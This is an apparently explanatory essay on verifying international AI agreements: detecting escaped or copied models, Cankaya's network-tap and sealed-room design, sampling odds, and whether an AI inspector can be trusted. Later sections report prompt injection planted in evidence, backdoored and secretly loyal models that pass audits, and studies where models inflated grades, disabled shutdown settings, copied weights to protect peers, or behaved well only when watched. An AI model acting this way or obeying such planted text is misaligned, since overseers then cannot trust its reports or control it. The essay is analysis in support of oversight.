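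Smaller models would be much harder to find. Scher describes AI systems as trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they can run on consumer hardware. Copying a model that fits on a gaming computer transfers less data, and millions of people own machines that could run it. The best chance to detect small models is probably as they escape, when the developer's logs may still show the transfer.

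Defenders can stop the spread without finding every copy at once. If each copy makes *c* new ones per month and survives for *m* months on average, it leaves *c* × *m* successors. The number of copies shrinks when that product is below one and grows when it is above one. At one new copy a month, removing each copy after two weeks would end the spread, while taking two months would let the number double with each generation. Tests of how often a copy succeeds in making another would let defenders estimate how quickly they must remove copies.

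## AI inspectors in a rival's data centre

A government can use satellite images and electricity records to find a large data centre, but not to tell which models run there. To learn that, it needs evidence from inside, which the owner has to agree to provide. Researchers call the owner the prover, because it has to show that it is following the rules, and the party that checks the evidence the verifier. The two might be rival states, or a company and its regulator.

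The verifier needs to learn whether the prover runs forbidden or copied models. The prover wants to reveal nothing else, since the same machines hold its weights, unpublished methods and customers' data. The verifier may have secrets too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who sees the test in advance can train a model to pass it. Checking for copying puts both sides' secrets at risk, because comparing weights requires both models' files and neither developer will hand over its own.

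Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that the prover's declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the required properties, that no undeclared work happens in known data centres, and that the prover has no hidden data centres. An AI inspector could help with the first three.

### Why use an AI

Harack argues that software, unlike a human visitor, need not retain what it inspects, because both parties can read all of its code and design it to keep and send only what the job requires. That is true of ordinary programs but only partly true of an AI inspector, since nobody can read a language model's weights and predict everything it will do. The parties can still control everything around the model, for example by giving it a file, limiting it to one of two answers, and then erasing its memory.

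In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each enters their wealth, the model answers, and the system deletes the figures. Cryptographers can already solve this puzzle with mathematical guarantees that no language model can match, but their methods need an exactly defined question. Nobody has an exact definition of code that trains one model on a competitor's outputs, yet a language model can read a program and judge whether it does that. Shumailov and colleagues accept weaker guarantees because the result is only as reliable as the model.

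AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes using human inspectors instead of AI ones. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. As Scher notes, this has a domestic precedent in the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Whole-Lab Inspection needs almost no new technology, so it could start sooner than any automated scheme. But it would show a rival's experts nearly everything the inspected side wants to hide, and governments would accept it only if they feared AI more than each other's spying.

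Arms-control inspectors have mostly combined monitoring equipment with site visits. Uppsala University (2026) found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. It recommends the same combination for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing as the main method and site visits as the backup.

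### How inspectors check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of the prover's problem. A warhead gives off radiation that identifies it, but a detailed measurement also reveals how it is built. They addressed this with the information barrier, a closed system that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and releases only an agreed result. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes two examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS did a similar job with custom hardware that performed a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

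Both sides have to trust such a box. The host fears that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to display "go". According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One reason is that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the impurities in its silicon. This adds no parts and is nearly impossible to spot even with an electron microscope.

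Inspecting a data centre is harder than inspecting a warhead. A warhead check involves one measurement and a short calculation, while an AI inspector may have to rerun parts of a frontier model on some of the most complex chips ever made. Chip makers sell a feature called confidential computing, which shields a calculation from the machine's owner and certifies what software is running. Harack describes a demonstration in which the charity OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that researchers have already broken such protections at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks on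 its H100 chip.

### Cankaya's design

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, tries to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. In his working paper, each side relies only on its own electronics, and they share only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the same light down two glass fibres. Either side can check under a microscope that a splitter contains no circuits.

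The verifier first installs network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers (perhaps a few hundred chips) to the outside. Each tap copies the traffic passing along its cable and converts slices of it into hashes. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the traffic. Changing one bit of the traffic changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes. A splitter gives the prover the same hashes, and the prover recalculates them to check that the tap is not leaking secrets.

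The prover stores the traffic and a list of what each part of it was, such as the answer to a customer's question. The prover can't later alter the traffic without detection, because it would no longer match the hashes that the verifier holds.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The prover sends the original traffic to a sealed room on its own site, together with the weights and settings needed to repeat the calculation. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the prover fails the challenge.

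The sealed room contains at least three small computer clusters from separate suppliers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded output. Inference verification against theft allows small rounding differences, but Cankaya wants an exact match, so the prover must also log details that affect rounding, such as how many requests a server processed together. A cluster can use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A simple controller gives them the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a sabotaged chip cannot just copy it.

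Once the clusters have reproduced the output, inspection software checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the use was allowed. The second check may need an AI inspector. The clusters then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If the checks find no problem, the result can be just the hashes the verifier asked about; otherwise, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The prover's equipment receives the signal and resends it at irregular times, so that neither the timing nor a flicker in the laser can carry a hidden message.

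A small leak remains because a malicious verifier could program its cluster to disagree on purpose and learn one bit about the data from the missing result. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, with an investigation when the verifier exceeds it.

Because the prover must keep records of its traffic, the verifier can re-examine them later with better software. A prover that cheats therefore has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones, until it is allowed to delete the records.

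### Recognising a copied model

The approved list makes this design useful against copying. The verifier would detect a stolen model that is not on the list as soon as it challenged one of the model's answers. A thief could try to get the copy approved under a new name, since even slight fine-tuning gives the file a different hash. The parties would therefore need to run a provenance test before adding any model to the list. The sealed room would suit this test because it could hold the weights of both the new model and the suspected original, compare them, and release a one-word result.

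Comparing weights doesn't detect distilled models, so an inspector could search a model's training data for another model's answers. One of Cankaya's suggested rules would require developers to commit to their training data with hashes.

Checking how a model was trained is harder than checking its answers. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, explains that an ordinary training run has few natural stopping points. To check one result, the verifier might have to rerun training from the last saved version of the model, using the whole data centre until it reached that result again. The post suggests that newer methods could help because they split training among separate groups of machines that exchange results only occasionally, so the verifier could repeat the work of one group.

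### A witness with four possible answers

Nobody has built Cankaya's full system, but several researchers have built prototypes of the inspector. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers the verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output. A choice among four answers carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

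so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits.

A limit is necessary because a dishonest verifier could extract a secret one bit at a time, for instance by asking whether the first digit of an encryption key is 1. The 80 bits from one session are too few to recover a 256-bit key, but four sessions could be enough. In a data centre with 10,000 audits a day, a verifier that chose one question in each audit could extract up to 2.5 kilobytes a day. The leak almost disappears if the parties fix the question in advance. When 999 answers in 1,000 are "compliant", each answer carries only about 0.01 bits on average.

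According to an article in War on the Rocks, each additional measure of assurance may expose something valuable, and better AI analysis helps a verifier both detect violations and guess more accurately about everything else. A long series of harmless verdicts, combined with the times and sizes of the workloads, might show a rival when a new model is coming.

Rowstron tested the auditor on 21 research papers whose code is public, treating the code as if it were secret. Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The auditor mostly answered "yes" when given the right paper, and Rowstron judged the exceptions to be correct. It answered "no" all 42 times when given a wrong paper chosen at random.

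The other three questions, such as whether an average programmer would call the code production quality, concerned only the code. Yet 18 of those 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers and kept the code the same. The auditor answered clear questions of fact reliably but was erratic on borderline judgements, which is a reason to base treaty rules on facts. In another trial, it noticed that the code for Rowstron's own system lacked the limit on questions that a draft of the paper described.

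An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 audits a day would require about 140 auditors running around the clock, which is a small load for a large data centre.

The prototype did not provide the secrecy that the design is meant to offer. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary protected hardware, so he emulated it. The auditor also relied on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which ran on outside servers, so the "private" code left the owner's machine. Rowstron expects protected AI chips to solve this, though rival states would doubt such chips for the reasons described above. A prover could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files. The signed record would preserve evidence of the attempt but might not prevent it.

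### Reading the hardware, or the code

Hausenloy and Li built an inspector that never sees the prover's text or weights. According to Cankaya, it is the model Claude with some added software, and it reads telemetry, meaning measurements of a chip's power, activity, memory use, clock speed and temperature. It returns a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals behind the verdict. In a demonstration, it classified workloads as training or inference and estimated model size.

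Telemetry is easier for a prover to share than customers' conversations, but it contains less of what the verifier needs. Two models of the same size and design do much the same arithmetic, whoever trained them, so an inspector that relies on telemetry could flag an undeclared training run but could hardly tell a stolen model from a legitimate one. Cankaya himself expects such coarse measurements to be insufficient against covert development. Related experiments are also small. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* used one chip at a time to examine whether power patterns can distinguish language-model training from other work, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips together.

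A third kind of inspector reads the prover's code. Scher suggests that AI developers who have declared themselves should have to pass all their research and production code through an AI reviewer, which might also read experiment logs and internal documents. The reviewer would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program. Scher puts this first among his twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Companies already use similar tools, such as Claude Code Review, to look for bugs. The reviewer could also catch distillation early by flagging a script that sends thousands of prompts to a competitor's model and saves the answers for training.

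Scher sees two main difficulties. The verifier has to know that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewer is competent, honest and hard to trick. Cankaya's recomputation would help with the first, because a prover that ran a different program from the one it submitted for review would struggle to reproduce the recorded output using the reviewed program.

### How many cheats a sample catches

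Rerunning every workload would double the cost of a data centre, so the verifier checks a sample. Let *V* be the number of violations, *s* the share of workloads that the verifier audits, and *r* the chance that the inspector recognises a violation when it audits one. If the sample is random and the inspector's errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *sr*)ⱽ.

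Suppose a data centre runs 10 million workloads in a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. The verifier audits 0.1 per cent of the workloads, and the inspector recognises 80 per cent of the violations in that sample. The chance of catching any particular violation is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent.

The inspector will also flag some innocent work. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, the 10,000 audits will produce about 10 false alarms a day, compared with an average of 0.8 genuine ones.

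| Share of workloads audited | Audits a day | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 violations | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 55% | 10 |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | 91% | 30 |
| 1% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 100 |

Larger samples catch more cheats, but in every row of the table only about 7 per cent of alarms are genuine. As with suspicious customer accounts, a lower false-positive rate would raise that share. The verifier can also rely on rules that need no judgement, such as whether a model is on the approved list, rather than on questions that often have no definite answer, such as whether a conversation about viruses was innocent.

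*If you can't trust then verify* offers a simpler rule. If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules, whatever the size of the data centre. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000, at which point, according to the post, cheating is almost impossible to hide.

That conclusion is too strong for small violations. Of 10 million workloads, 0.03 per cent is 3,000, so the prover in the example could run its 1,000 forbidden workloads every day and stay under the ceiling. The rule also assumes that the inspector never misses a violation. And it applies only when no check raises an alarm, which would happen on about one day in 22,000 if the inspector produced ten false alarms a day on average. On other days, the verifier would have to investigate and explain each alarm before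 applying the rule.

Sampling works well against large violations. A company that served a stolen model to the public would generate millions of forbidden workloads, and the verifier would catch some of them almost at once. But a weapons designer might need only a few hundred answers from a forbidden model, and the verifier would probably miss them.

### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

A 55 per cent chance of detection may still be enough to prevent cheating. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. A state that has signed a treaty fits the description, since it wants the other side to go on complying. If *p* is the chance of exposure, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from cheating, the verifier deters the cheat when

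*pC* > *G*.

If the chance of detection is 55 per cent, the loss from exposure has to be only about 1.8 times the gain to deter cheating. Detection also becomes more likely over time. A prover that ran 1,000 forbidden workloads every day for a month would be practically certain to trigger a genuine alarm. Cankaya contrasts the prover, which has to escape detection every time, with an attacker in ordinary computer security, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

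All this assumes that an alarm exposes the cheat, but a failed check does not show its cause. The prover may have run a forbidden model, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the inspector may have misread an unusual request. A prover that knows this can cheat a little and blame the equipment. If the verifier could prove the cause of only one genuine alarm in ten, the chance of exposure in the example would fall from 55 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the loss from exposure would have to be 13 times the gain to deter cheating. Over a month of daily cheating, the chance would still reach about 91 per cent, though the proven case would come among some 300 false alarms.

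The verifier can't treat every alarm as a violation, because ten accusations a day would soon end the treaty. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He proposes that the parties test the system together to learn what its usual errors look like. They would also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral party's computer in the sealed room could judge the case, or that human inspectors could visit. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation open because they are partly political. His design still depends on the investigation, since unexplained alarms would not deter violations.

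Some cheats would not mind exposure. A government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage within weeks might accept the end of the treaty. So might a faction that had seized a data centre, or an AI system acting against its owner's wishes. Inspection provides at best an early warning against them.

### How much of this exists

Ordinary versions of many components are already on sale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. But most versions that could withstand a hostile state exist only as designs.

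| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Companies sell ordinary ones; engineers have yet to validate a version for rival states |
| Exact recomputation | Cankaya has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a small model |
| Sealed room with three clusters | Paper design, with simpler nuclear precedents |
| AI inspector | Prototypes by Rowstron and by Hausenloy and Li |
| Procedure for explaining alarms | Outline only |

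The taps should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Taps on the much busier links inside it are harder to install, but monitoring a training run may require them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe how to hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster.

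Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative to the sealed room. They let a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is far too slow for checking every answer, but it could be used to check a sample. He estimates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of that size. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips.

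*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could get around hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Cankaya is aiming for equipment that a state could install in weeks or months, but someone has to design and test it first. A few years is far longer than closed models' lead over open-weight ones.

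A prover could also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks operators can realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a three-terabyte model would take about 760 years, but the same channel could carry about 2.7 million tokens of text a day, enough for more than 5,000 long answers. Jamming and filters can therefore keep a large model's weights inside, but a few people could still use a forbidden model without the taps recording its answers.

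Cankaya's design does not address data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. A state could open every declared site to inspection and run a forbidden model on undeclared compute elsewhere. In the sampling formula, *s* is zero for those machines, so extra audits at the declared sites do not help. The verifier would need a reliable count of the world's AI chips, or the methods used to find hidden projects, before a clean inspection could be evidence about the state as a whole. Inspection would still make cheating less useful, because a prover could no longer use its largest clusters for forbidden work. However, a stolen model can run on a few chips in a building that inspectors have no reason to visit.

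## Whether the inspecting AI can be trusted

The sampling calculations for data centres assumed that an AI inspector recognises 80 per cent of the violations it examines. The real figure could be far lower. The inspector might misjudge evidence, or the prover might plant text that misleads it. The inspector's developer might have trained it to favour one side, and it might be reluctant to report another AI system. Extra audits will not catch a violation that the inspector never recognises.

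### Mistakes that a fixed rule would catch

A September 2026 experiment in network management clearly shows the risk that an inspecting AI will simply make mistakes. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI agents that change router settings. After each change, trusted software collects the routers' responses into a dossier, and a language model judges whether the dossier proves that the change worked. The researchers made four altered copies of each of six sound dossiers, giving each copy one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from an undeclared command, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw output.

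Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each dossier three times without being told which ones were altered. Both accepted all 30 dossiers every time, though 24 were altered. A simple program with fixed rules rejected those 24 and accepted the 6 sound ones.

The comparison favours the program, because the team wrote its rules for exactly these four defects and it would miss a fifth kind. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones of December 2026, and the dossiers come from only six tasks. Even if the dossiers counted as 24 independent trials, a model that catches as many as 12 per cent of such defects could plausibly miss all 24. Rowstron's auditor, which used a larger model, rejected all 42 mismatched research papers, so language models can spot some bad evidence.

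The error rate is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier inspector would perform, but the type of error is relevant. A paper that doesn't match its code looks wrong, whereas the altered dossiers looked right despite having the wrong date or origin. A prover could try the same thing by handing over last week's log, or a tidy summary instead of the raw records.

The obvious remedy is to use fixed rules to check every exact requirement, as Cankaya's design does with its hashes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to questions that need some judgement. Language models propose checks, run them and review the results, but an ordinary program computes the verdict. If a check fails to run, the claim stays "not verified".

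They tested this on 36 computing tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some successful and some not. Their system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 when the same model simply scored each attempt. The real gap may be smaller, because a tie for first counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had worked. In arms control, someone would also need to investigate every "not verified" result, like any other alarm.

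### Text planted in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and has no reliable way to keep the two apart. A prover could add a code comment telling any reviewer that the file has already been cleared and the right answer is "compliant". Security researchers call this prompt injection. Restricting the inspector to four possible answers limits what it can leak but doesn't solve this problem, because the prover only needs it to answer "compliant".

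An unsupported assertion can change a model's verdict even if it contains no command. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked eleven models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to internal data. Hu varied the accompanying note, which contained either no claim of authorisation, a claim marked "unverified", or a flat statement that the action was authorised.

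| Model | Approval with no claim | With a claim marked "unverified" | With a bare claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |

Hu stresses the jump between the last two columns, which shows the effect of losing a warning label. For an inspector, the first and last columns are the better comparison, since a prover who plants a false claim will not label it unverified. In that comparison, one unsupported sentence raised approval by at least 22 percentage points in each of these models. The effect was smaller on a separate set of plainly harmful requests, where average approval rose from 16 to 30 per cent.

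An AI inspector with millions of records to cover may have to work from summaries written by other models, which can easily drop the label showing that a claim is unverified. When Hu passed notes marked "unverified" through a summarising model and a model that compresses memories, the word often disappeared, and three monitors then approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims did not reliably help, because some still approved the actions and others began refusing legitimate requests.

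Hu recommends storing each claim's verification status in a separate data field that stays attached to the claim, so that no summary can drop it. In an inspection, software outside the prover's control would have to fill in that field. The inspector could also examine each program twice, once with the comments and once without, and report any change in its verdict. This check would not work for staff messages, because the text is the evidence.

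Most of Hu's models are small, and Hu deliberately chose borderline actions, so a frontier inspector may do much better. But Hu's notes were far milder than a real attack. A hostile state could test wordings on a copy of the inspector until one worked.

### Hidden loyalty

A model's developer can give it a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on. A backdoored inspector might work properly until its input contained a certain phrase, then answer "compliant". A prover that had trained the inspector could put the phrase in its own files to get that answer. The verifier could hardly find the phrase by trial and error, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

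A model's secret loyalty need not depend on a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did so in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations. It almost never did so for other politicians, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

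They then questioned the models with five auditing techniques. None detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique detected the loyalty 17 per cent of the time. Arms-control inspectors would be closer to this second case, because the obvious suspicion is that the inspecting AI favours the party that supplied it.

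A backdoor must be somewhere in a model's weights, but examining them does not always reveal it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a script that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens that the change affects most. A language model reads this one-page list and judges whether the update is suspicious. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a small model and only 7 of 320 clean ones. But it flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often use for fine-tuning. It flagged 41 of those adapters when it instead read a comparison of the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning.

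Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method, but Khilar (2026) did, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's own method identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and put misleading changes there instead. It also failed when the attacker trained the model to suppress the signal the method relies on, which did not make the backdoor less effective.

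Even stronger AI models can't yet reliably detect backdoors by reading a model's weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell which of two adapters was backdoored. It was right 13 times out of 32 at one reasoning setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one, about what guessing would achieve. Specialised models do better. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes one that detects unfamiliar backdoors with an AUC of 0.93 for one type of attack and 0.81 across a wider range, including some attacks designed to evade such tests. An AUC of 0.81 means that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one about four times in five. That is good enough for screening, but not for certifying that an inspecting AI is safe to use when a treaty depends on it.

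*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a class of networks whose first layer consists of random numbers can carry backdoors that leave no statistical trace in the weights. Language models are built differently, so the proof does not settle whether they can carry such backdoors. Khilar notes that proofs of this kind assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, and cites an argument that an examiner can reconstruct backdoors that a model learned from poisoned training data. A state that builds its own inspector can set the weights directly, so its rivals can't rely on that argument. They would also lack the trusted earlier version that Bulut and Khilar both need for comparison.

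No one can read a frontier model from end to end. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

### Building an inspector that rivals could accept

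Two rivals could train the inspector together, so that each sees all its training data. Lamerton and Roger provide some support for this. Claude Haiku 4.5, reading random samples of training data, picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it also became less precise.

A careful saboteur would use far less poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a collection of a billion documents, the parties would have to read about 12 million at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of the 250. AI systems could read that many, or even the whole collection, but they would also have to recognise the document as poisoned. Joint training would also require the rivals to share some of the methods they most want to protect, unless they settled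 for an older and weaker model.

Publishing the inspector would let outside researchers look for backdoors for as long as they liked, but it would also give every prover a copy to practise deceiving. This risk is smaller for fixed rules than for language models, because knowing that a hash must match does not help anyone forge a match.

Using several inspectors from different suppliers looks more promising against disloyalty. Suppose the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply one, and any single alarm starts an investigation. If the prover's model failed to report a violation, the other two could still report it. The verifier's model could still make false accusations, but investigators can check these, whereas nobody investigates a violation that no inspector has reported.

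Several inspectors help less with ordinary mistakes. If three inspectors each missed 20 per cent of violations independently, all three would miss 0.8 per cent, though together they could raise up to three times as many false alarms as one. But the two models in the dossier experiment, which came from the same company, accepted the same 24 defective files. Models from different companies may share weaknesses too, because developers train on similar data and sometimes on one another's outputs.

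### Models that protect other models

An AI that polices other AI systems has to report some that may then be shut down. In spring 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California tested whether models would do this. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model working for an invented company had to grade another AI system or manage the server that held that system's weights. Files available to the model showed that doing the job honestly would lead to the other system being shut down. The researchers did not tell the model to prevent this.

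All seven models in the study sometimes protected the other system by inflating its grades, changing the settings that controlled its shutdown, or copying its weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the files described it as having worked well with the other system before. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Some models behaved properly only when they believed people were watching.

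These results need some caution. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research in which similar scheming by models to save themselves almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the models' goals. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language, but acknowledged that the team doesn't know why the models behave this way. They may be playing a role familiar from fiction, or applying a rule against causing harm too broadly.

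*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed the basic pattern in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less stable. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different numbers when it reran that model. More reasoning made Gemini more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

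The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job, and the models protected the human about as much. This makes solidarity among AIs an unlikely explanation, but an inspector that is too lenient to report a violation fails whatever the cause of its leniency. The models were most protective of trusted partners. An inspector would normally have no history with the system it examines, but an AI guard that has worked beside a developer's other agents for months would have one.

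*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding the identity of the model under review. Inspectors could go further and hide the consequences of the review. A system can compare two weights files and return a number without being told that a match will lead to deletion. The consequences are harder to hide from an AI that has to find and disable escaped copies, as Karnofsky's idea of containment may require.

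The replication gives one reason to doubt that training would reduce the tendency. The overall rate of misconduct hardly changed across three stages of training the small open model OLMo-3-7B. The model copied weights less often, but it more often behaved well only when observed. Lindsey reports a broader version of the problem at Anthropic, where alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An inspector that passed every test before deployment might therefore behave differently in a rival's data centre. Agents in ordinary use have already weakened the systems monitoring them.

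Song recommends monitoring models' written reasoning, which often revealed their plans in her experiments. This safeguard is weakening because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Who checks the inspector

These failures lead to an objection to the whole proposal. Before anyone lets an AI system police others, they must establish that it is honest and competent. If they have a method that works on very capable systems, they could apply it directly to every other powerful model and might not need an AI inspector. If they have no such method, they can't trust the inspector. Having another AI check the inspector doesn't solve the problem, because they would need to establish that the second AI is honest and competent too.

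The objection is strongest when the danger is misaligned AI, which was Karnofsky's main concern, and weaker when the danger is misuse. Guards and inspectors would still be needed even if there were a perfect test of a model's honesty, because the test would not stop a thief from copying the weights or a terrorist from removing the safeguards.

An unreliable inspector can also be worse than none. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that work on alignment can create a false sense of security and lead people to skip other precautions. A government that got clean reports every day might cut back on whistleblower rewards and intelligence work, the methods that Scher expects to find most hidden projects. Guest and colleagues add that a perfectly aligned system is still harmful if the people it obeys want to misuse it, and a loyal AI could help its owner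 seize power.

Supporters can reply that an inspector needs to be trusted only with one narrow task, and can do it with no network access, no memory between cases and no power to act. Fixed rules can check its evidence, and people can review its alarms. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, similarly consider it comparatively safe to automate AI safety research tasks where an objective benchmark decides whether the work succeeded. They cite an argument that the danger lies in tasks where flawed human judgement would let errors pass. In their experiments, AI systems working on ten measurable faults, such as deception, produced better remedies than 28 experienced people did.

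Human reviewers who check only the inspector's alarms would never find the violations it missed, and rechecking a random sample of its clean verdicts would reveal few of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 audits a day, a reviewer who rechecked 300 clean verdicts daily would find a missed violation on less than one day in a hundred. Planting known violations among the real cases is more efficient. If 60 are planted and the inspector catches them all, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 5 per cent.

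Planted cases measure how often the inspecting AI makes mistakes, and can measure how well it resists manipulation if some contain misleading text. They do not reveal a hidden loyalty, because an inspector that is disloyal only when it sees a secret trigger would catch every planted case without that trigger. To guard against one, the verifier has to rely on rival inspectors, control over the training data, or rules that leave the model nothing to decide.

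The reply therefore works best for the simplest tasks, such as matching hashes, checking a model against an approved list or comparing two sets of weights. An ordinary program can do most of this work. The case for an AGI-level inspector depends on the tasks that no fixed rule covers, such as judging whether unfamiliar code breaks a treaty or piecing together signs of a hidden project. People also find it hardest to tell whether the AI was right on those tasks.

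## From detection to enforcement

Detecting a copied model changes nothing until somebody acts on the finding. The possible responses range from a private warning to an air strike, and the harsher ones need stronger evidence because a mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *H* the harm that acting on a real violation would prevent, and *E* the harm of acting against an innocent party. Acting is worthwhile only if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*E*, which means

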